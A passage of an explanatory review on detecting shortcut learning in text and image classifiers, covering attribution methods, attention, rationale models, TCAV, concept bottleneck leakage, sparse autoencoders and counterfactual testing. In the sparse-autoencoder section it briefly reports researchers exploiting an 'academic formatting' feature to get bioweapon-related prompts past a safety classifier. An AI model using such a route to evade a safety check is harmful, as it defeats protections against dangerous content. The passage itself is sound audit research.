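The best method for one model could work poorly for the other. The length of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.87 for BERT on all nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the words in the two-word rules, and its precision for single words in the Wikipedia comments was 0.37.

### The same method with different settings

The first two rows of the table use the same gradients. BERT represents each word as a vector of 768 numbers, and the gradient has one value for each, which the user has to reduce to a single score. Averaging lets positive and negative values cancel. If a word had only two numbers, with gradients of 0.9 and −0.9, the average would be 0 even though the output is sensitive to both. The length of the gradient vector, √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.27, reflects this sensitivity but loses the sign, so it cannot show which label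 the word supports.

This choice can determine whether a study finds shortcuts at all. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averages and found single planted words in short film reviews only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging.

Integrated Gradients was just as sensitive to its baseline. For BERT and single words in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.59 with an all-zero baseline, 0.99 with the mask token, and 0.28 with the padding token. On single sentences, the padding token was best, at 0.79. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME did improve when the number of altered copies of each text increased from 100 to 1,000, with its precision for single words in the Wikipedia comments rising from 0.67 to 0.98.

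An auditor can't tell from highlights alone which attribution method or setting suits the model. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues show, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of the gradient, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could find evidence for or against this in those scores. A trial run with a planted shortcut, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, would help the developer choose between methods. The published figures are a rougher guide, because each comes from a single training run.

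### Names and identity words

An invented word looks suspicious when highlighted. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue in a sentiment classifier built on the 2019 language model GPT-2. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in only 0.3% of the reviews, but accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers substituted the "negative" actor's name.

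They then put either that name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews and compared the names' attribution scores. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method from the same paper did about as well as LIME, with a wider gap between the scores. It finds attention heads (components that move information between word positions) whose output pushes strongly toward one label, then traces that output to the words those heads draw information from. With these heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, which is good evidence that much of the shortcut's effect passed through them.

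A reader who sees an actor's name highlighted as evidence of a bad film will probably question it. But if only 0.3% of reviews contain such a name, a random sample of 100 reviews has about a 26% chance of including at least one.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied identity words, which name a race, gender or religion and already occur in real data. They tested 16 variants of attribution methods on classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. Some classifiers were versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Others were general-purpose language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, prompted with a definition of hate speech and the comment. To measure a model's reliance on an identity word, they swapped it for another, such as "black" for "white", and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer changed.

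Within a single model, the scores were informative. The team took 4,000 predictions by the language model Qwen3-4B on comments that mention race, and flagged the half in which the identity word had the largest gradient. The swap moved the model's answer by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. Some of this contrast may reflect confidence, because changing any word tends to have little effect when a model is almost certain. Asking Qwen3-4B whether each prediction relied on bias worked far worse. The model flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and the swap moved these less than it moved the others.

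Attributions did poorly at identifying the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by the average attribution score of identity words, but no attribution method consistently matched the simpler procedure of swapping those words in a validation set. Swapping ranked the prompted language models perfectly, and it usually takes less computation. An auditor who approves a model because its identity words get low scores is relying on this kind of comparison of attribution scores.

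Wang and colleagues left out models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the attributions went mainly to that reasoning instead of the comment. Many current language models reason in writing first. An auditor of such a model would also have to explain how the comment led to the reasoning.

Researchers can compare attribution methods on language models without planting a shortcut. They keep each word with a probability that depends on its attribution score, then measure how the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a bias in this procedure. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so the comparison partly reflects how much text is kept rather than which words.

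### Attention to "a" and "the"

Some networks produce a weight for each word as part of their own calculation, so nobody has to choose an attribution method. An attention layer represents a text as a weighted average of its words' vectors:

h = Σ aᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the vector for word i, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. People often read these weights as attributions.

Zhou and colleagues tested this reading on 12,000 beer reviews. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their classifier was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%, still barely more than their share of the words.

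In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6%. The attention weights also varied widely between training runs.

An article can have a large influence on the prediction even when it receives little attention. In these classifiers, an LSTM processes the words before the attention layer does, so the vector for "beer" may already encode whether "a" or "the" came before it. Attention to "beer" can then carry that information to the prediction.

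Someone who noticed a highlighted "the" might still dismiss it as unimportant. A few highlighted texts are a poor guide to the others. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) computed SHAP scores for an ordinary sentiment classifier. In one review, "for" scored −0.02, which suggests that the classifier ignores such function words. Across the dataset, however, more than a third of function words scored above 0.05 or below −0.05. In the same review, "memorable" scored 0.48, but only 3.1% of words with a more positive meaning scored at least that high.

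### Models that select their own evidence

In a rationale model, a selector network picks some of the words, called the rationale, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone. On the simpler beer task, rationale models did far better than attention. Zhou and colleagues set them to select between 7% and 15% of the words, and all but one chose articles almost as well as possible. The exception tended to pick the first few words of each review.

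On the harder task, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles. But some models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, selected uninformative articles and left out informative ones. A reader would conclude that the uninformative articles affected the answer, although the predictor did not use them.

In a rationale model, a selector passes only some of a text's words to the predictor, but this does not necessarily rule out a shortcut. The selector reads the whole text, and its choice of words can convey the answer. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how this can create a correlation that the dataset does not contain. In one of their examples, a model correctly classified a beer's appearance as positive from a rationale that contained only a period.

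Suppose that half of the reviews are positive and that every review contains both a period and a comma. Neither mark predicts the label. Now suppose the selector picks the period from 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and the comma from the rest. Then

P(positive | review contains a period) = 0.5

P(positive | selector picks the period) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

A predictor that receives only the punctuation mark will be right 90% of the time. Training optimizes the two networks jointly for accuracy, so it can strengthen a slight initial bias of this kind.

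Such a rationale can lead an auditor to see a false shortcut or miss a real one. The period looks like a shortcut, although the selector may have picked it based on the review's sentiment. A selector could also respond to a spurious trait, such as the writer's style, and signal the result with a harmless word like "nice". The trait would then affect the output without appearing in the rationale.

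Liu and colleagues support their account with an experiment in which the selector picked 10% of each review without being rewarded for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first predictor did not do well on new reviews and so may have memorized the fragments, and the second was not trained on fragments.

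They also trained a second selector to pick words that would make the predictor give the wrong answer, and it usually succeeded. To fix this, they trained the predictor to treat these words as uninformative, which reduced the second selector's success to about chance. In all 12 comparisons on beer and hotel reviews, the resulting rationales were closer than the standard model's to the words that people had marked as relevant.

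### Testing patterns that no single word carries

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for shortcuts such as overlap and length by writing each suspected pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One program returns true if the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. They tried this on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset.

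1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns. It proposed 625 for MNLI, and 172 remained after the software had repaired faulty programs and removed duplicates.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. The ten with the highest scores went on to the next step.
3. The software screens each pattern on examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. A pattern passes if the classifier gives the pattern's label more often there than when the pattern is absent. All ten passed for both classifiers.
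4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label still holds.

For each pair of texts, the researchers then compute

Δp = p(pattern's label | rewritten text) − p(pattern's label | original text)

They conclude that a classifier relies on a pattern if the average Δp is clearly negative. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of the patterns, with the average Δp for BERT in percentage points.

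| Pattern | Label it suggests | Average change | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| A word like "there" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | −6.8 | yes | no |
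| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | −7.4 | no | no |

Highlighting words could have drawn attention to the negations, but not to the rules about shared words and length. A training method that compensates for the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed to make rules about shared words fail, which is further evidence that the patterns mattered.

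Of all ten patterns, the one in the last row had the strongest correlation with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance. The general point is right, but the example is doubtful. Its average change of −7.4 points is about as large as the changes for some confirmed patterns. Only 1% of the contradictions contain this pattern, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

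The procedure also doesn't establish whether a pattern is spurious. On a dataset of toxic comments, it confirmed all ten patterns. Several were mentions of race or religion, but the one with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity. On film reviews, it tested 13 lists of sentiment words and confirmed none, but the classifiers may still have relied on sentiment words. The rewriting had to preserve the sentiment, so it presumably replaced one positive word with another.

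Rewriting a text to remove one pattern can also change other things. When several patterns occur in the same text, the language model removes them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of each. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

The method can find only patterns that a program can detect in the text, which excludes topic, style and other latent traits. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench 2, a collection of chatbot answers that researchers use to test models of human preferences. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests. They acknowledge that this part may contain either no superficial cues or cues that their programs cannot express.

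## Can explanations in terms of concepts or learned internal features find what pixel maps miss?

Brightness affects all 50,176 pixels of a photograph, but a network may represent it with a single internal number, called an activation. Examining the activations could then reveal one large effect where a pixel map shows thousands of tiny ones. A trait can correspond to one activation or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's activations. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an image as a whole can encode a concept, and recommends attributing the output to the concept instead of to pixels.

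When explanations use concepts or learned internal features, it still matters whether the network uses a trait or only encodes it. It also matters whether the list of traits is complete, meaning that the network uses nothing outside it. An auditor needs a complete list to rule out reliance on spurious traits.

### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of their tests. Software runs both sets through the network, records the activations a(x) at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector v at right angles to the classifier's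 boundary is the direction for "striped". For each zebra photograph x, the software then computes how fast the zebra score h would rise if the activations moved in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

A set of meaningless pictures also produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

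Concept explanations can detect reliance on diffuse traits. Suppose one activation records an image's average brightness and the class score rises with it. A set of bright pictures then gives a direction along which the class score's derivative is positive for every image, so the TCAV score for "bright" is 1.

To compare TCAV with attribution maps, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions were always right for one network and often or always random words for others. The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely followed these estimates. They then showed 50 people maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People answered correctly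 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV can't find a shortcut nobody has thought of, because the user has to supply examples of each concept it tests. The caption experiment doesn't show otherwise, since the caption was named in advance as a candidate for both TCAV and the participants. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only anatomical concepts, TCAV did not detect the tag they had planted.

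TCAV can also miss a concept that the user supplies. The two-feature hospital model outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ for disease x₁ and tag x₂. If a layer records both features as activations, the derivative in the tag's direction is 1 − x₁, which is 0 for every patient with the disease. The tag's TCAV score for the class "sick" is therefore 0, even though the tag alone makes the model label a healthy patient "sick". The score also ignores the size of the effect, since a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

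### Concepts that occur together

The direction that TCAV finds depends on everything that distinguishes the example pictures from the others. Suppose a layer has one activation for disease and one for the tag, and the network's output depends only on disease. An auditor collects tagged X-rays, which all happen to come from sick patients, and untagged ones from healthy patients. The two groups have activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the best separating direction is (0.71, 0.71). The derivative of the output in this direction is 0.71 for every patient, so the tag gets a TCAV score of 1 even though the network doesn't use it.

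To avoid this, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking all the examples for a suspected artifact from one class. If every example comes from a sick patient, the groups are at (1, 1) and (1, 0), the direction becomes (0, 1), and the derivative is correctly 0. But this requires sick patients without tags, who are rare when a model is likely to use the tag as a shortcut.

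Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced the same effect with a trained network. Their artificial images contained shapes with various colors and textures, and one class was "striped triangles" of any color. When any shape could have any color, only "striped" and "triangle" got high scores for this class. When the only red shapes were triangles, "red" got a high score too. They consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. That accuracy supports their view but doesn't prove it, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle, so the network could have used it as extra evidence without making a mistake.

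The scores can also depend on which layer the auditor chooses. In 23% of the combinations of concept and class that Nicolson and colleagues tested on the artificial images, the direction of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers was opposite to that in the rest. For a network trained on everyday photographs, the figure was 14%. They also tested a skin-cancer classifier for reliance on rulers, which appear in some of the photographs. The score from one layer suggested that a ruler made "malignant" more likely, and the score from a later layer suggested the opposite. The linear classifiers for "ruler" were almost equally accurate in both layers, so an auditor could not use accuracy to choose between the two scores.

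High accuracy does not even show that a direction represents the concept it is named after. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each of 148 kinds of object. For "horse", for example, they collected 50 pictures without a horse that the probe had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained a second probe to recognize those. These second probes averaged 74% accuracy at telling pictures with the object from pictures without it, though they had never been trained on the object, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

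The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary probes rely heavily on accompanying cues, but some of the similarity arises because they used the first probe to select the second probe's training pictures. The accuracy result is more troubling for an auditor, because a probe for "hospital tag" could score well by detecting the kind of patient who usually wears one.

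### Models that have to go through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the image for a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" and "long beak", and a second, usually simple model predicts the label from those scores alone. If the list has no entry for the scanner, it seems that the scanner can affect the label only by changing the score of a named concept. That would be a much stronger guarantee than an attribution map offers.

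The guarantee fails when the scores contain information about something other than the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose every patient in a sample has cloudy lungs but only half have pneumonia, so the concept "cloudy lungs" does not help predict who has pneumonia. Suppose also that the concept score is 0.9 for X-rays from a portable scanner and 0.8 for the rest, and that 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others had a portable X-ray. A label predictor that predicts pneumonia when the score is above 0.85 is right 90% of the time. The explanation for every patient is that the lungs are probably cloudy, which is true, but the prediction depends entirely on which scanner was used.

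Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage as

leakage = max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label))

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another and H(label) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the pneumonia example, the true concept carries no information about the label, while the score carries 0.53 bits out of 1, so the leakage is 0.53.

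A concept network's scores can leak information about a task even when the network wasn't trained on that task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to predict from these two scores whether the digit was odd or even, using labels the first network had never received. Both concepts were false for every digit, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores vary with how much a digit looks like a 4 or a 5, and that resemblance is related to which digit it is.

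Another of their experiments shows that the scores for a model's named concepts can also carry information about a missing one. The label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two determine the label when they agree and leave it to a guess when they differ, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The trained model reached 0.999. Each of the two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the quantities were unrelated in the data. If the missing concept had been a spurious trait, the model would have relied on it without listing it.

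Alshami and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. The PartImageNet dataset has photographs of 158 classes but only 40 concepts for parts of objects, such as wheels or legs. A model trained on the true concepts classified about 12% of the photographs correctly. Bottleneck models that passed along graded scores or vectors reached 71–75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the best predictor could achieve with the true concepts. By that definition, about 60 percentage points of the bottleneck models' accuracy came from leakage. Their concept predictions were 98–99% accurate, so checking those would not have revealed the leakage.

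Models that pass on only a yes or no for each concept hardly leaked, and reached 9–10%. When the concepts are informative enough, this restriction barely reduces accuracy. On bird photographs with detailed annotations, these models were right 72–73% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary network. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that yes-or-no answers can also leak, because even a modest number of meaningless ones can describe the data surprisingly well.

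A low leakage score does not always mean that a model relies on its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, ECBM. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Another test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The concepts then carry no information about the label, so accuracy above chance means that the model is using other information.

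Even a bottleneck without leakage doesn't explain how the concepts are predicted. If a network predicts a fracture line whenever it detects a certain scanner, the label predictor receives only a yes or no for that concept, and the explanation names a fracture rather than the scanner. The bird models show that this worry is realistic. When Alshami and colleagues tested them on artificial pictures in which one attribute of a bird had been swapped for another, the models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance. They seem to have memorized which attributes go with which species instead of learning to detect each attribute.

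Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, and a model that can use only the listed concepts may be too inaccurate to be useful, as the 9–10% accuracy on PartImageNet illustrates. Users may still be able to improve a leaky model's predictions by correcting its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcut learning easier, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks. This is a reasonable defense of leaky models as tools, but it means that a leaky bottleneck gives an auditor no more protection against unlisted traits than an ordinary network does.

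### Scoring single neurons

An auditor can also look for the shortcut in the network's own units. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, give each neuron in the last layer before the output a spurious score:

s = average over images of (marked area inside the artifact) / (total marked area)

The marked area is the part of the image that Grad-CAM highlights for that neuron, so the score depends on an attribution map. The score also requires a person to outline the artifact first, so it can't be computed for a trait without a location, such as blur.

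They applied it to classifiers of skin photographs. Colored patches appeared in nearly half of the benign training images but none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-18 network recognized 57% of malignant cases in ordinary test images but only 37% when the researchers inserted a patch, which shows that it relied on the patch. The table gives the effect of several changes to the network. "Worst group" is the combination of diagnosis and patch on which the network was least accurate.

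| Change to ResNet-18 | Accuracy in worst group | Average neuron score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Switch off neurons that score above 0.7 | 40% | not reported |
| Retrain only the final layer, on balanced groups | 71% | 0.39 |
| Remove connections throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Switching off the neurons most suspected of encoding the patch barely helped. Le and colleagues conclude that they cannot find a complete set of neurons that encode the patch, because many neurons respond to both the patch and the skin, and nobody knows how they interact. Retraining the final layer helped a great deal but did not change the average score. Retraining changed how the network combined its neurons, which a score for individual neurons doesn't measure.

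Scores can also be misleading when compared across architectures. A vision transformer, a network that compares all parts of an image with each other, had an average neuron score of only 0.23 on the same task because its neurons' maps were more spread out. Yet its accuracy in the worst group was 16%, so it depended on the patch more than ResNet-18 did.

### Splitting activations into learned features

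If single neurons mix several traits, a better set of units might separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such units from the activations, without labels. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of features f(x), most of them 0 for any given input, and then rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec

Here σ sets small or negative values to 0, and training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimize the average of

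‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fⱼ(x)|

The first part penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the balance. People then describe each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Autoencoder features don't have to be named in advance, so they can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on such features to recognize prompts about biological weapons. One feature, which responded to academic formatting, counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless, and the researchers exploited it to get harmful prompts past the classifier. The classifier's only inputs were the features, so it could not have relied on anything else, but an auditor who uses an autoencoder to explain an existing network doesn't have that assurance.

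Muhamed and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate signs of gender from professional content in short biographies. According to Aparin and colleagues, removing the gender shortcut improved a classifier's accuracy. But people can already label examples of this trait, so a simple linear probe is an obvious alternative. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features had no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks. The main reason to use an autoencoder in an audit is therefore to look for traits that nobody has labeled.

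### Switching off shortcut features in image classifiers

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers for images in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted an autoencoder to a trained classifier's last internal layer and measured each feature's correlation with the presence of a known shortcut. They then zeroed the 1% of features with the highest correlations and passed the rebuilt activations to the classifier's unchanged final layer. They tested this on the skin photographs with colored patches and on images of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of which had the matching background in training.

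The table gives the accuracy in the worst group when the researchers had 25 labeled images from each group. They compared their method with retraining the final layer, as in Le and colleagues' study, and with training on equal-sized groups.

| Network and images | Original | Features switched off | Final layer retrained | Trained on equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
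| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| AlexNet, birds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% |

The first row is impressive, especially since 25 images per group are easy to collect. The advantage shrinks with more labels. With 200 labeled images per group, retraining the final layer of ResNet-50 gave 73.0% on the skin images, almost the same as the 74.8% from switching off features. On the bird images, AlexNet did worse with switching off features than with either alternative.

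Switching features off changed the outputs, which is evidence that the model uses these features and doesn't just encode them. But the researchers selected the features by their correlation with the shortcut, and the study does not report the effect of switching off a random 1% instead. For ResNet-50 on birds, accuracy rose sharply as the first features were switched off, then stayed about level until more than 70% were off. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcut and valid features are cleanly separated, but it could also mean that most features contribute little to the classification.

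The method needs images labeled by whether they contain the shortcut, so it can repair a problem that is already known. In the last row, more than half of the worst group was still misclassified, so switching off the features that correlate best with a trait does not guarantee that the trait stops affecting the output.

### How a trait can escape the list of features

A trait can be missing from the features because the autoencoder left it in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, regardless of how the classifier uses them. Suppose a disease shifts the activations by 1 in one direction and a scanner shifts them by 0.1 in a perpendicular direction. If each direction has its own feature and the sparsity penalty has weight λ, the objective is lowest when each feature's value is the size of the shift minus λ/2, or 0 if that is negative.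 With λ = 0.2, the disease feature is 0.9 and the scanner feature is 0.

Now suppose the classifier gives the disease direction a weight of 1 and the scanner direction a weight of 20. The scanner then changes the output by 2 and the disease by only 1, but the scanner doesn't appear in the list of features. An auditor can check for this by running the classifier on x̂ instead of x and comparing the outputs. A large difference shows that the error contains something important but doesn't identify it. A small average difference is less informative, because a trait that affects few inputs hardly changes the average.

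A trait can also be spread over so many features that none of them stands out, just as brightness is spread over pixels. Aparin and colleagues trained autoencoders on two speech-processing networks and found that they had to remove 19–27% of the features before a property of the recording, such as the speaker's gender or accent, was no longer recoverable. They describe this as effective separation, and it leaves most features untouched. But their autoencoders had about 6,000 features, so an auditor would have to recognize more than a thousand of them as belonging to the same trait.

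The features also depend on the random starting point of training. In the same study, just over half of the features had a close match in a second autoencoder trained on the same layer, so a trait that has its own feature in one autoencoder might not have one in another. Aparin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of more than 200 autoencoders by Karvonen and colleagues, in which a better balance of reconstruction accuracy and sparsity did not always make an autoencoder more useful for removing biases.

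Finally, the trait may have its own feature, but the feature's description may be misleading. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 for the few X-rays that show a metal tag and 0.5 for the thousands from a particular scanner. An auditor who looks at the 15 images with the highest values will see a tag in each and label it the tag feature. But in most of the predictions the feature affects, it is active because of the scanner.

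Automated checks of whether a feature has a single meaning often share this weakness. Alshami and colleagues compared two checks that use only the 15 images with the highest values for a feature. One uses a language model to describe the highlighted regions, and the other compares the regions using a vision network. The first rated two methods based on sparse autoencoders among the least consistent, while the second's results matched earlier user studies, which found that these methods' features mostly had one meaning. Neither check would detect a second meaning that appears only in images where the feature's value is lower.

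### Which features are real, and is anything missing?

With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar addressed this using a statistical method called knockoffs. For each feature, software generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label. It then trains a classifier on the real and fake features together and computes

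Wⱼ = |weight of real feature j| − |weight of its copy|

If feature j is unrelated to the label, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. Enkhbayar applied this method to a small language model's features on sentences from film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. It selected 129 of 512 features, and about 13 or fewer of those 129 should be false discoveries.

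This controls false alarms but not misses. Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features (1.6%) with the highest average activation. A feature for ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews could easily be too rare to pass that filter. A feature that the method doesn't select may also be relevant but too weak to detect, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the 75% it didn't select carry no relevant signal.

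Enkhbayar describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns rather than spurious correlations. But the test measures whether a feature helps predict the correct label, not whether the language model uses it. A shortcut would also pass, because a spurious trait does predict the label in the training data.

To rule out shortcuts, an auditor would need to know that the list of concepts or features is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set of concepts C complete for a task if the input X has almost nothing to add about the label Y once the concepts are known:

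I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

An audit would use the network's output in place of the label. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes one such measure, ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values to assess how far a set of concepts suffices to explain a model's predictions.

A list can be sufficient in this sense and still omit the only trait that the network uses. Suppose a network uses only the tag, in the hospital where the tag matches the diagnosis for 90% of the 1,000 patients. A list whose only concept is "disease" predicts 900 of the network's outputs correctly. If the tag matched every diagnosis, the same list would predict all 1,000.

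## Which tests can show that a model does not rely on a given trait?

An auditor who already suspects the hospital's tag can run the model on X-rays with and without it, and doesn't need a complete list of the network's features. Researchers call two inputs that differ only in the tested trait a counterfactual pair. If the output differs within a pair, the model relies on the trait for that input. The spurious score and UNMASK's rewritten texts both work this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also favor querying the model directly once someone can say which change matters.

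### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the auditor picks 300 patients at random and edits each X-ray, removing the tag if there is one and adding one if there is not. None of the model's decisions changes. If the true share of patients whose decision depends on the tag were r, the probability of this result would be

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

If changing the trait changed the model's decision in 1% of pairs, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 pairs would be 4.9%. An auditor who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. With n pairs and no changes, the 95% upper limit on the share is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which gives 9.5% for 30 pairs and 0.1% for 3,000. A single changed decision among the 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%.

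The limit holds only for the population from which the auditor drew the pairs. The two-feature hospital model labels a patient sick if it detects either the disease or the tag. If all 300 patients had the disease, editing the tag would change no decisions, although the tag alone determines the label for patients without the disease. If the auditor only removed tags, 10% of the decisions would change, because 50 of the 500 tagged patients are healthy. If the auditor chose patients at random and added missing tags as well as removing existing ones, half would change.

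Small subgroups have the same problem. If 5% of the patients are children, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if none of those 15 pairs shows a change, the share of children with a change could still be as high as 18%.

A trait can also have a large effect on a model's score without changing its decision. If a patient scores 0.95 with the tag and 0.60 without it, and the threshold is 0.5, the decision stays the same. The tag might change the decision for a patient with fainter signs of disease, so auditors should record the scores as well. Testing more traits also raises the chance of at least one wrong result. If an auditor tests 20 traits, keeping 95% confidence in all 20 results together raises the limit for each from 1% to 2%.

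### Edits that change more than the trait

Removing a metal tag from a picture is easy, but editing many other traits requires software that generates images. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) combined two existing image generators into a tool that adds a named disease to a patient's chest X-ray. They wanted to know whether classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another. Very sick patients often have several diseases at once, so a model could treat an enlarged heart as a sign of pneumonia.

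A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding was present in 89–99% of the images. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which were present in only 76% and 70% of their respective images.

They then edited X-rays that had no recorded findings and ran four existing models on the original and edited versions. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Ark+ was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

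Some of these changes may be correct responses to the edited image. The heart also looked enlarged in 92% of the images after the tool added fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% after edits for the other diseases. A model that raises its score for an enlarged heart after a pneumonia edit may therefore be right. Enlarged hearts less easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs also changed the scores for hernia. However, Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for a radiologist to see.

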